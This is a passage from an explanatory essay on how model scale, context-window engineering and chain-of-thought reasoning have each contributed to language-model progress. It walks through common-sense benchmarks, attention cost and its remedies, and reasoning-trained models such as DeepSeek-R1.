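| HellaSwag | 25% | 28.0% to 79.1% | 25.8% to 57.0% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 51.3% to 71.1% | 48.5% to 50.8% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 42.0% to 50.2% | 35.5% to 36.3% |
| PIQA | 50% | 62.6% to 80.5% | 60.2% to 73.2% |

Size clearly helped, since neither the text nor the way of answering changed. On WinoGrande, nearly all of the 20-point gain depended on the model seeing the question. On PIQA, 13 of the 18 points came from the answer options alone, which Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to surface cues. That explanation may be a little harsh, because a model that rejects an absurd household tip without seeing the task is using some knowledge of the world. Scores on Social IQa, which is about other people's feelings and intentions, barely changed.

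Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a line to these gains and estimated that a model would need at least 1.4 trillion parameters to match people on HellaSwag and more than 100 trillion on the other three tests. They suggested looking for common sense in other sources, such as images or physical experience. UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter model trained specifically on common-sense questions, already beat Gopher on every test.

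The 100-trillion figure is misleading, however, because the Gopher models differed in parameters but not in training tokens, which left the largest one short of data, as Chinchilla later showed. The same shortage may explain why the largest models of the time scored so similarly on HellaSwag. GPT-3 scored 78.9%, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), while Gopher scored 79.1% and Megatron-Turing NLG, with three times GPT-3's parameters, scored 80.2%.

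Scores also depended heavily on prompt format and scoring formula. On Gopher's 7-billion-parameter sibling, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best and worst combinations of the two differed by 19.7 points on HellaSwag, while moving to Gopher, a model 40 times larger, added only 9.6 points. Critics and defenders of scale could therefore have reported very different levels of common sense for the same model.

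Across 152 tasks, Rae and colleagues found that Gopher's advantage over smaller models in the same family was unusually small in mathematics, logic and common sense. In common sense, this was because the smaller models already did fairly well, which left less room to improve. But in some mathematical and logical tasks, including high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. They concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce a breakthrough in certain kinds of mathematical or logical reasoning, but did not extend that conclusion to common sense.

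### LeCun's pushed table

LeCun argued that some common sense was out of reach at any size. In January 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Yann LeCun*, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, he said, but "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." A machine trained on text would therefore never learn it, even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is". His argument has three steps:

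1. No text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table.
2. A model trained only on text can learn only what some text explains.
3. So no such model will learn this fact, however large it is.

The claim that a model learns only what some text spells out was wrong. Few writers have probably described stirring lemonade with a cookie, yet GPT-3 predicted what would happen, presumably from descriptions of wet biscuits and stirred drinks. It also correctly predicted that a table too wide for a doorway could go through without its legs. Tracking which things rest on which helps a model predict the next word across many stories about spilled cups and moved furniture, even if no story states the rule. The GPT-3 of 2022 is a better test of LeCun's claim than current models because it was trained on text and code, never on images.

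The claim that no text contains the fact is also weak, and the transcript of LeCun's interview now contains it. A later model that correctly answers his exact question may have learned the answer from that transcript, so a fair test would change the objects and the setting.

LeCun has since relied on the broader claim from his essay with Browning, that text alone cannot lead to human-level understanding. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports his supporting calculation that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight in 16,000 waking hours as the largest language models take in from text. A model's correct answer about a pushed table cannot refute the broader claim, which is about the overall level a system reaches and is consistent with the possibility that text may teach many particular facts.

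### New models and old prompts

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a user gave it the 15 prompts from Alexander's post, and it answered all of them correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. Commenters suspected that the prompts were in its training data, since Marcus's lists and Alexander's post were public. One replied that those pages mostly contained GPT-3's wrong completions, which would be unlikely to teach a model the right ones. The user also reworded a couple of the prompts and got equally good answers. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 heavily on human feedback and has not disclosed its size, so this result too is little evidence of how much of the gain came from scale.

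Marcus had argued in June 2022 that fixing particular prompts did not show that a model had acquired the general ability, and that GPT-3's successors remained weak at physical, social and practical reasoning and at keeping track of objects. He offered to bet that, within a day of unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet in a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten because he expected Marcus and Davis to win.

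The two men disagreed about what such failures would prove. Marcus took them as evidence that a model has no working picture of the world. Alexander answered that people fail this way too, and reported that a five-year-old had scored 73% on Marcus's questions against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a weak comparison, but the choice of standard matters, because given a day, two experts can probably find failures both in a model that errs half the time and in one that errs once in a thousand questions. Comparing a model's failure rate on new questions with people's rate on the same questions would distinguish the two models. New questions would also address Marcus's fair complaint about published prompts, because they cannot have leaked into the training data.

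Marcus still held to his view three years after ChatGPT's release. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he recalled predicting in December 2022 that GPT-4's reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would be unreliable. Reasoning models have since made the mathematical part of that complaint out of date. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post from February 2025, says that because these models can check their work, they do much better on tasks that earlier ones failed. By late 2026 the leading models easily answer the everyday questions on the 2020 lists. Harder questions, like the one about the impossible photograph, require working through several facts before answering, and extra training on reasoning has helped more with these than size has.

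## Context length

Developers choose a model's context window when they design and train it, so a larger model does not automatically accept more text. Meta's LLaMA models of 2023 ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and all accepted up to 2,048 tokens, the same as GPT-3 three years earlier. Developers kept windows short because long ones required more computation and memory.

Complaints about a model's memory can concern how much text it accepts, how well it uses that text, or whether it learns from it. A model may accept a 500-page contract and still miss a clause on page 300. Reading a document also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model loses the contents once the document leaves the window. The 2022 debate was mainly about window size, and engineering has largely solved that problem. Models still use long texts unevenly, and the clearest gains there have come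 from a new method.

### Why long windows seemed to need a new architecture

The computationally intensive operation is attention, which lets each token in a Transformer draw information from other tokens. The network turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it multiplies *i*'s query by the key of each token *j*, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for *j*. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. For a whole text, this is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* are the stacked queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax produces the weights.

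The case for a new design ran as follows:

1. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*² comparisons.
2. No algorithm can compute attention exactly in substantially fewer steps.
3. A cost that grows with the square of the length is unaffordable for long texts.
4. Long context windows therefore need an architecture that replaces attention.

The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 2,048 tokens takes about 4.2 million comparisons, and a text of a million tokens takes a trillion, which is about 238,000 times as many comparisons for 488 times as many tokens. Models that generate text compare each token only with itself and earlier ones, which roughly halves both totals but leaves the ratio about the same.

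In September 2022 Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that this growth is unavoidable if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis holds, roughly, that no algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be true is much faster than trying every combination of true and false. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) describes it as a strengthening of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved it. In its simplest form, the argument turns a problem known to be hard under the hypothesis into an attention calculation:

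1. Take two sets of *n* vectors, *a* and *b*, made of zeros and ones. Under the hypothesis, finding out whether any pair has a dot product of at least *t* takes close to *n*² steps.
2. Feed the vectors into attention so that output *i* is the sum over *j* of e^(*C*·*aᵢ*·*bⱼ*), where *C* is a constant.
3. If no pair reaches *t*, every output is at most *n*·e^(*C*(*t*−1)). If some pair does, at least one output is e^(*Ct*) or more.
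4. With *C* = 2 ln *n*, the second figure is *n* times the first, so a glance at the outputs settles the question.
5. A much faster way of computing attention would therefore solve the pair problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

This version leaves out the step that makes the weights add up to 1, but a similar proof covers the version that includes it. The bound also applies to approximations that keep every output within a fixed percentage of the true value. But it concerns the worst possible inputs, and Duman Keles and colleagues left typical inputs as an open question. It also describes only how fast the amount of computation grows, and that amount can grow quickly from a very low starting point.

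*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, which by 2022 was the leading candidate to replace attention. S4 reads its input in order and keeps a fixed-size summary, *x*. At step *k* it computes *x*ₖ = *Ax*ₖ₋₁ + *Bu*ₖ, where *u*ₖ is the new input, and outputs *y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ. Each step takes the same amount of computation regardless of how much input came before. S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, a visual puzzle presented as a sequence of 16,384 pixels. It scored 88%, while all earlier models had scored about 50%, the level of chance. On ordinary text it was still slightly worse than Transformers. Even de Freitas, despite his confidence in scale, expected better memory to come from research on network designs.

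Within a year, a Transformer had also beaten chance on Path-X. It scored just 61.4%, but the only change was that it could now process a sequence that long. Attention still compares every token with every other, and the lower bound still holds, but it was a mistake to assume that the computation would be impractical. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of S4 and its successors, still described Transformers as "infeasible for very long sequences" a year after Google had presented one with a window of a million tokens.

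### Making attention cheaper

The Transformer that beat chance on Path-X used FlashAttention, which exploits the fact that chips often spend more time moving data than calculating. Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip of the time, had 40 to 80 GB of main memory and a tiny amount of on-chip memory about ten times as fast. Standard software wrote the whole table of *n*² scores to main memory and then read it back. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided this in four steps:

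1. Split the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory.
2. Compute the scores for one pair of blocks there.
3. Add their contribution to the output, keeping a running maximum and total for each token so that the weights come out right at the end.
4. Discard the scores and move on to the next pair.

The method gives the same result as standard attention. In a test on GPT-2, it raised the number of arithmetic operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, because it computes some scores twice during training. But it cut traffic to main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The memory needed grew in proportion to the context length rather than its square. As *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out, computation and traffic are both still quadratic, but with a far smaller constant.

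More efficient attention did not by itself help models already trained on short texts. Attention ignores word order unless the network adds information about position. LLaMA adds it with rotary encoding, which treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*, position then affects the score only through the distance *m* − *n*. Training on 2,048 tokens includes no longer distances, and the model's scores there can be badly wrong. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The smallest LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.20 on books at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model.

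Position interpolation squeezes the new positions into the old range. To extend a window from *L* to *L*′ tokens, it replaces position *m* with *mL*/*L*′. If *L* is 2,048 and *L*′ is 8,192, position 8,000 becomes 2,000 and position 8,001 becomes 2,000.25. Rotations work just as well with fractions, and every distance now falls within the range the model was trained on. After only 1,000 steps of further training on next-token prediction, the small LLaMA could read 32,768 tokens. Its perplexity at 2,048 tokens was almost unchanged at 7.23, and at 32,768 tokens it was 6.77, so the model was making some use of the extra text. Training on longer texts without the rescaling was far less effective, extending the usable window from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens in more than 10,000 steps.

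*YaRN* (2023), a later refinement of position interpolation, reports that the extra training takes a few billion tokens, several orders of magnitude fewer than pretraining. Position interpolation changes neither the training objective nor the way the model answers, so it counts as engineering in the sense used here. The limit on context length had looked like a property of the model, but it came from the formula that encodes position.

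### The memory needed for a million tokens

A model that is generating text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so that it need not recompute them for every new one. This store is the key-value cache, and its size follows from the shape of the network. GPT-3 had 96 layers and used 12,288 numbers per token in each. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes, the sum is:

96 layers × 12,288 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 MB per token

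At 2,048 tokens, the key-value cache takes 9.7 GB, which fits on one A100. At a million tokens, it takes 4.7 TB for a single conversation, enough to fill 59 of the 80 GB A100s. These figures don't include the memory for the model's parameters.

Much of this storage turned out to be unnecessary. Each layer of a Transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. GPT-3 had 96 heads per layer, each with its own keys and values of 128 numbers. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, and in multi-query attention all of them do. Every head keeps its own queries, so the heads can still weight the text differently. Applied to a model of GPT-3's shape, sharing has this effect:

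| Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache per token | At 2,048 tokens | At a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (no sharing) | 4.7 MB | 9.7 GB | 4.7 TB |
| 8 | 0.39 MB | 0.81 GB | 393 GB |
| 1 | 0.05 MB | 0.10 GB | 49 GB |

Sharing also reduces the data that FlashAttention has to move, so the two techniques reinforce each other.

Training on long texts also takes a lot of memory, because the chips must store the output of every layer for every token. For 100 million tokens, this takes more than 1,000 GB even in a modest model. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) spreads the text over many chips arranged in a ring. Each chip holds one block of the text and computes attention between its own queries and a block of keys and values. Meanwhile, it passes those keys and values to the next chip and receives another block from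 the previous one. Once the blocks have gone all the way around the ring, every query has been compared with every key.

The quadratic cost helps here because the computation for a block of *c* tokens grows with *c*², while the data to pass on grows only with *c*. In a large enough block, the transfer finishes before the computation does and adds no time. On A100s with fast links, a block of about 1,000 tokens is large enough. With 32 A100s, the longest text on which Liu and colleagues could train a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 128,000 tokens to about 4 million. The method removes the memory limit but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, so if 32 chips share a text 32 times as long, each does 32 times as much attention work.

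### Sparse attention

Some developers have since stopped computing every comparison. In the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 model of 2025, a small scoring network picks out a limited number of earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), adds compression and mixes two kinds of layer:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every few neighboring tokens into one entry. A cheap scoring step rates all the entries, and the new token attends only to the best ones.
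- Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into each entry, and the new token attends to all of the entries.

Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most. With a million tokens in the window, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek estimates that the cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a common design with eight shared sets of keys and values. In a model of GPT-3's shape, a cache that small would take about 8 GB for a million tokens, less than GPT-3 needed for 2,048 tokens.

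Sparse attention partly supports the 2022 argument. DeepSeek calls the computation required by ordinary attention "a prohibitive bottleneck for ultra-long contexts", and its solution changes the design of the network. But V4 is still a Transformer pretrained to predict the next token. Strictly speaking, its attention computation is still quadratic, because the scoring step rates every earlier entry for each new token, but there are far fewer entries and rating each one takes little computation. V4 also does not contradict the lower bound, which applies to algorithms that must closely reproduce ordinary attention on any input. DeepSeek trained the network to use an operation that takes less computation, so it does not need to reproduce ordinary attention.

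The ideas behind S4 are still used as components of hybrid models. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites several designs that combine attention with state-space layers or other recurrent layers that need little compute. It also cites MiniMax's M3, another open model from 2026, which has sparse attention and a million-token window.

### From 2,048 tokens to a million

Liu and colleagues listed the longest context windows available in 2023. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) cites Google's report on Gemini 1.5, whose title refers to "millions of tokens of context". The figures for the newest models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory.

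| Date | Model | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,000 |
| 2023 | MPT (MosaicML) | 65,000 |
| 2023 | Claude | 100,000 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | 1 million or more |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | 1 million |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 million |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 |

In November 2026 the news site EconoTimes reported that a cloud provider's catalog lists Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, with the same size context window as Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

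Windows thus grew almost 500-fold in four years and have hardly grown in the two years since, at least in commercial products. One of the papers cited in *Latent Sparse Attention* deals with contexts of 16 million tokens, so technical limits don't explain the pause. Price probably explains it partly. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, but the price doubles for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A 272,000-token input therefore costs $2.18, and one at the 922,000-token limit costs $14.75, or 6.8 times as much for 3.4 times the text. Another likely reason is that models use the distant parts of a long window poorly, which makes a longer window less valuable.

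### How well models use a long window

The simplest test is to hide one odd sentence, such as a passkey, in a long text and ask the model to repeat it. Passing shows that the model can access the sentence, but the model can do this by matching words. Harder tests soon revealed weaknesses. One, named after the paper *Lost in the Middle* (2023), is that models answer better when the relevant passage is near the beginning or end of the input than in the middle.

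NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can find information in a text without relying on words that match the question. For example, a question might ask who has been to Dresden when the text mentions only someone who lives beside the Semper Opera House, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In the same year, a report by Chroma, which makes databases for AI applications, popularized the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's performance as its input grows, even when the task stays the same.

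Both weaknesses persist. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from fixed options instead of writing text. Accuracy fell as the input grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, both on a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa and on BABILong, which scatters the facts needed for simple reasoning through a long text. Sixteen thousand tokens is less than 2% of the context window DeepSeek advertises. All three models made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

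Answering questions about documents is closer to everyday use. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length. Much of the loss came from models inventing answers to questions about things the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3, for example, did this 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

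In the same study, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters lost 27.7 points, and the version with 405 billion, nearly six times as many, lost 26.5. Both models date from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 may hold up better, but the comparison does not support the idea that size alone solves the problem.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse on longer texts. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) cites findings that length alone impairs reasoning, even when the right passage has been found, and other work linking the failures to the complexity of the reasoning. The title of *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) suggests another explanation, that other passages compete with the relevant one. These explanations are compatible, since a longer text usually contains more distracting passages and gives the model more to combine.

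*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) supports the emphasis on difficulty. It kept the input of its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens while making the tasks harder in several ways. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several models did well on the basic versions, but the scores of all of them collapsed as the difficulty rose. Length alone can't explain the collapse, since it stayed the same. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

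### What written reasoning and notes add

DeepSeek's own tests at a million tokens show how much depends on the way a model answers. V4 comes in two sizes, and each can answer directly or write out long reasoning first. The pretraining data were about equally large, at 32 and 33 trillion tokens. This gives all four scores needed to separate the effect of size from that of method. On CorpusQA, which asks questions about a large collection of documents, the accuracy figures were:

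| | Answering directly | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) | 15.5% | 60.5% |
| V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | 35.6% | 62.0% |

Size alone added 20.1 points and reasoning alone added 45.0. Together they added only 46.5, an interaction of −18.6 points, which means the two gains overlap. With reasoning switched on, the small model nearly matched one with more than five times as many parameters. On MRCR, a test of retrieval from a very long conversation, size alone added 7.2 points, reasoning alone added 41.2, and both together added 46.0. DeepSeek had trained both models to reason, so the left-hand column shows reasoning models with their reasoning switched off. These may do worse than models trained to answer directly.

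Reasoning probably helps because the model can copy the relevant passages into its own notes, close to the answer and away from distractions. It does not remove the decline. V4's retrieval was stable up to about 128,000 tokens and worsened beyond that. At a million tokens, the best CorpusQA score in the comparison was 71.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

For tasks too long for any context window, developers commonly have models write notes and reread them later. Anthropic says that its Claude Fable 5 model stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. In a test of web research, DeepSeek capped the context at 512,000 tokens, half of what V4 accepts, and had its software discard accumulated material along the way. A model can do better with a short, relevant context than with everything it has read, provided that its notes contain the right information.

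## Reasoning in written steps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for a model of GPT-3's size, or about two per parameter. A model that answers immediately has to find the answer with that much computation. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each extra token adds another round of computation, which can build on the results of earlier rounds.

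Having to answer in one go limits language models at arithmetic, planning and self-verification, where each result depends on earlier ones. Larger models overcome this only slowly, because they do more computation per token but still have to answer in one go.

### A forecast of 10 quadrillion parameters

In October 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al.) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. One asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets if they share four batches of two dozen. Cobbe and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

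"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) trained GPT-3 models of several sizes further on 7,500 grade-school math problems with worked solutions, let the models use a calculator, and tested them on another 1,000 problems. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extending that line, the paper estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. It also estimated that GPT-3 would need at least 100 times as much training data of this kind to reach the same accuracy. The paper called the extrapolation from model size naive and used it to argue for methods that scale better.

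The models in this forecast already wrote out their solutions. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The remaining weakness was that one wrong step usually ruined everything after it, so they trained a second model as a checker:

1. Train a model on the worked solutions.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
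3. Train the checker on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right.
4. For a new problem, write 100 solutions and submit the one that the checker rates highest.

The 6-billion-parameter model with a checker slightly outscored the 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the checker improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. Accuracy started to fall beyond 400 solutions per problem because, with that many candidates, the checker gave some wrong solutions high scores.

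Models passed 80% in June 2022, eight months after the forecast, when researchers at Peking University and Microsoft reached 83.2% with OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which probably had about as many parameters as GPT-3. Their method, DiVeRSe, sampled many written solutions from varied prompts and used a trained checker to weight the votes for each final answer. The forecast was right about how size would affect the 2021 method, but a better method arrived long before a model of the required size could.

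### Prompting for steps

A simpler technique had appeared in January 2022. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in the prompt and did no training. In one test question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

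They tried both kinds of prompt on three sizes of Google's PaLM. These were the results on GSM8K:

| PaLM parameters | Answering directly | Writing steps first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest model writing steps beat the smallest one answering directly by 52.0 points. Scale alone accounts for 13.0 of these points and chain of thought alone for −0.8. The remaining 39.8 points, or 77% of the gain, come from the interaction between the two. The interaction still accounts for 61% of the gain when scores are converted to log-odds, so it does not depend on measuring in percentages. Testing only the small model would have made written steps seem useless, and a 68-fold increase in size would have seemed to help very little if only direct answers had been tested.

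Writing out steps probably helps large models more than small ones because errors multiply. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes five steps without error only 17% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. They read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to a single missing step and 7 to other causes. The largest PaLM corrected many errors of every type. For example, when a problem asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one converted feet to inches first and answered 8.

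The benefit of written steps also depends on how many operations a problem requires. On word problems that take a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without steps. On a set that requires several operations, steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

To test what the steps contribute, Wei and colleagues varied the prompt for LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters. The model scored 6.5% on GSM8K when answering directly and 14.3% when writing steps first. Writing the steps after the answer gave 6.1%, so the benefit did not come only from activating relevant knowledge. Writing a row of dots before the answer gave 6.4%, although the dots also added rounds of computation. Extra computation evidently helps only when the tokens contain partial results that the model can use.

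In May, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that even the worked examples were unnecessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer produced large gains on tests of arithmetic, logic and symbol manipulation. Gwern's warning that sampling cannot prove the absence of knowledge was right in this case, since existing models could do more than the usual way of testing them had shown. Kojima concluded that researchers should look for such abilities before collecting new training data.

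### Why steps make harder problems solvable

A year later, *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explained mathematically why direct answers fail, treating the Transformer as a circuit. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many calculations the network can do one after another.

Computer scientists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. The class TC⁰ contains problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is, whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length, and whose parts can count how many of their inputs are switched on. In the class NC¹, the parts are simpler but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The argument about direct answers runs as follows:

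1. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers, modest size and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰.
2. Working out an arithmetic expression with brackets is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC¹.
3. If NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, then no Transformer of this kind can evaluate every such expression.
4. Making the model wider does not help unless its size grows faster than any power of the input's length.

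The same holds for solving systems of linear equations. But Feng and colleagues proved that a small Transformer can do both tasks if it writes out the steps. Five layers are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four for equations. For arithmetic, the model repeatedly rewrites the expression, doing one operation each time. Given 7 × (3 + 2) − 4, for instance, it writes 7 × 5 − 4, then 35 − 4, then 31. The proofs use a limited set of numbers so that each fits in one token, which excludes the difficulty of long numbers.

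Written steps work because they let a model perform more calculations in sequence. Each new token passes through every layer and can draw on the tokens before it, so a five-layer model that writes 100 tokens can perform up to 500 layers of calculation in sequence. A model that answers directly therefore lacks sequential computation more than total computation. This would also explain the result with the dots. Each dot gives the model another round of computation, but because every dot is the same, the dots carry no result from one round to the next. The test was not decisive, because LaMDA had not been trained to use dots.

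How many steps a model needs depends on the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a Transformer can solve when the number of written steps grows at different rates with the length of the input, *n*:

| Number of written steps | What the Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more, and still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
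| About *n* | Also any task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states while reading |
| Some power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of *n* |

For the last row, they showed that a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. Their construction uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly altered network, and the gaps between the rows depend on unproved conjectures like the one above. According to the August 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, essentially all known results still place Transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, while unlimited written steps let them imitate any Turing machine.

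These theorems guarantee that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained Transformers on four tasks. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. Models trained on worked steps learned the tasks and handled inputs longer than those in their training data. The theorems also apply only beyond some unspecified length. A grade-school problem with five steps might well be short enough for GPT-3's 96 layers to solve directly, so the theorems do not prove that GPT-3 failed on such problems for lack of depth. They do imply that a larger model answering directly would still fail at some greater length.

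### Training models to reason

Prompting makes a model write steps but doesn't improve them. Developers could train the model on solutions written by people, but these are expensive and often omit the checks and changes of plan that a model would benefit from learning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers doesn't require human-written solutions.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this kind of model widely known. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI later that year, attributes o1's better performance to additional processing while answering. It also reports that Orion, a next-generation model, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were moving effort away from pretraining. The accounts of Orion came from anonymous employees, so they are weak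 evidence about exactly how much the gains from pretraining had slowed.

OpenAI kept its training procedure secret. DeepSeek published one in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero learned as follows:

1. Sample: take a question with a known answer, and have the model write 16 solutions.
2. Check: a program compares each final answer with the correct one or, for computer code, runs the solution on test cases.
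3. Reward: each solution earns points for a correct answer and for using the required format.
4. Compare: subtract the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, *A* = (*r* − mean)/standard deviation.
5. Update: adjust the parameters to make the tokens of solutions with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.
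6. Repeat with new questions.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1 point, that the others earn 0, and that the format points are equal. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method doesn't reward particular steps, so the model can reason in any way that leads to right answers.

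DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, each on 512 solutions, for about 5.3 million solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each problem 16 times and submitted the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked earlier steps and tried other approaches.

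This run nearly isolates the effect of the method. DeepSeek used the same 671-billion-parameter base model, V3-Base, throughout and skipped instruction tuning. The prompt always asked for reasoning before the answer, so the 62-point gain did not come from simply asking for steps. As in the comparison of GPT-4o with its successors, though, the gain still combines the method's own effect with the interaction between the method and a model of that size.

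R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one solution, and it was weaker at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in several stages that added human-style examples and ratings. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, so the extra stages made little difference to its mathematics.

DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it. V3-Base's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code. It also included web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says this was unintentional. Some of R1-Zero's apparent discoveries may therefore have come from reasoning already published in other models' answers.

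### Were the solutions already in the base model?

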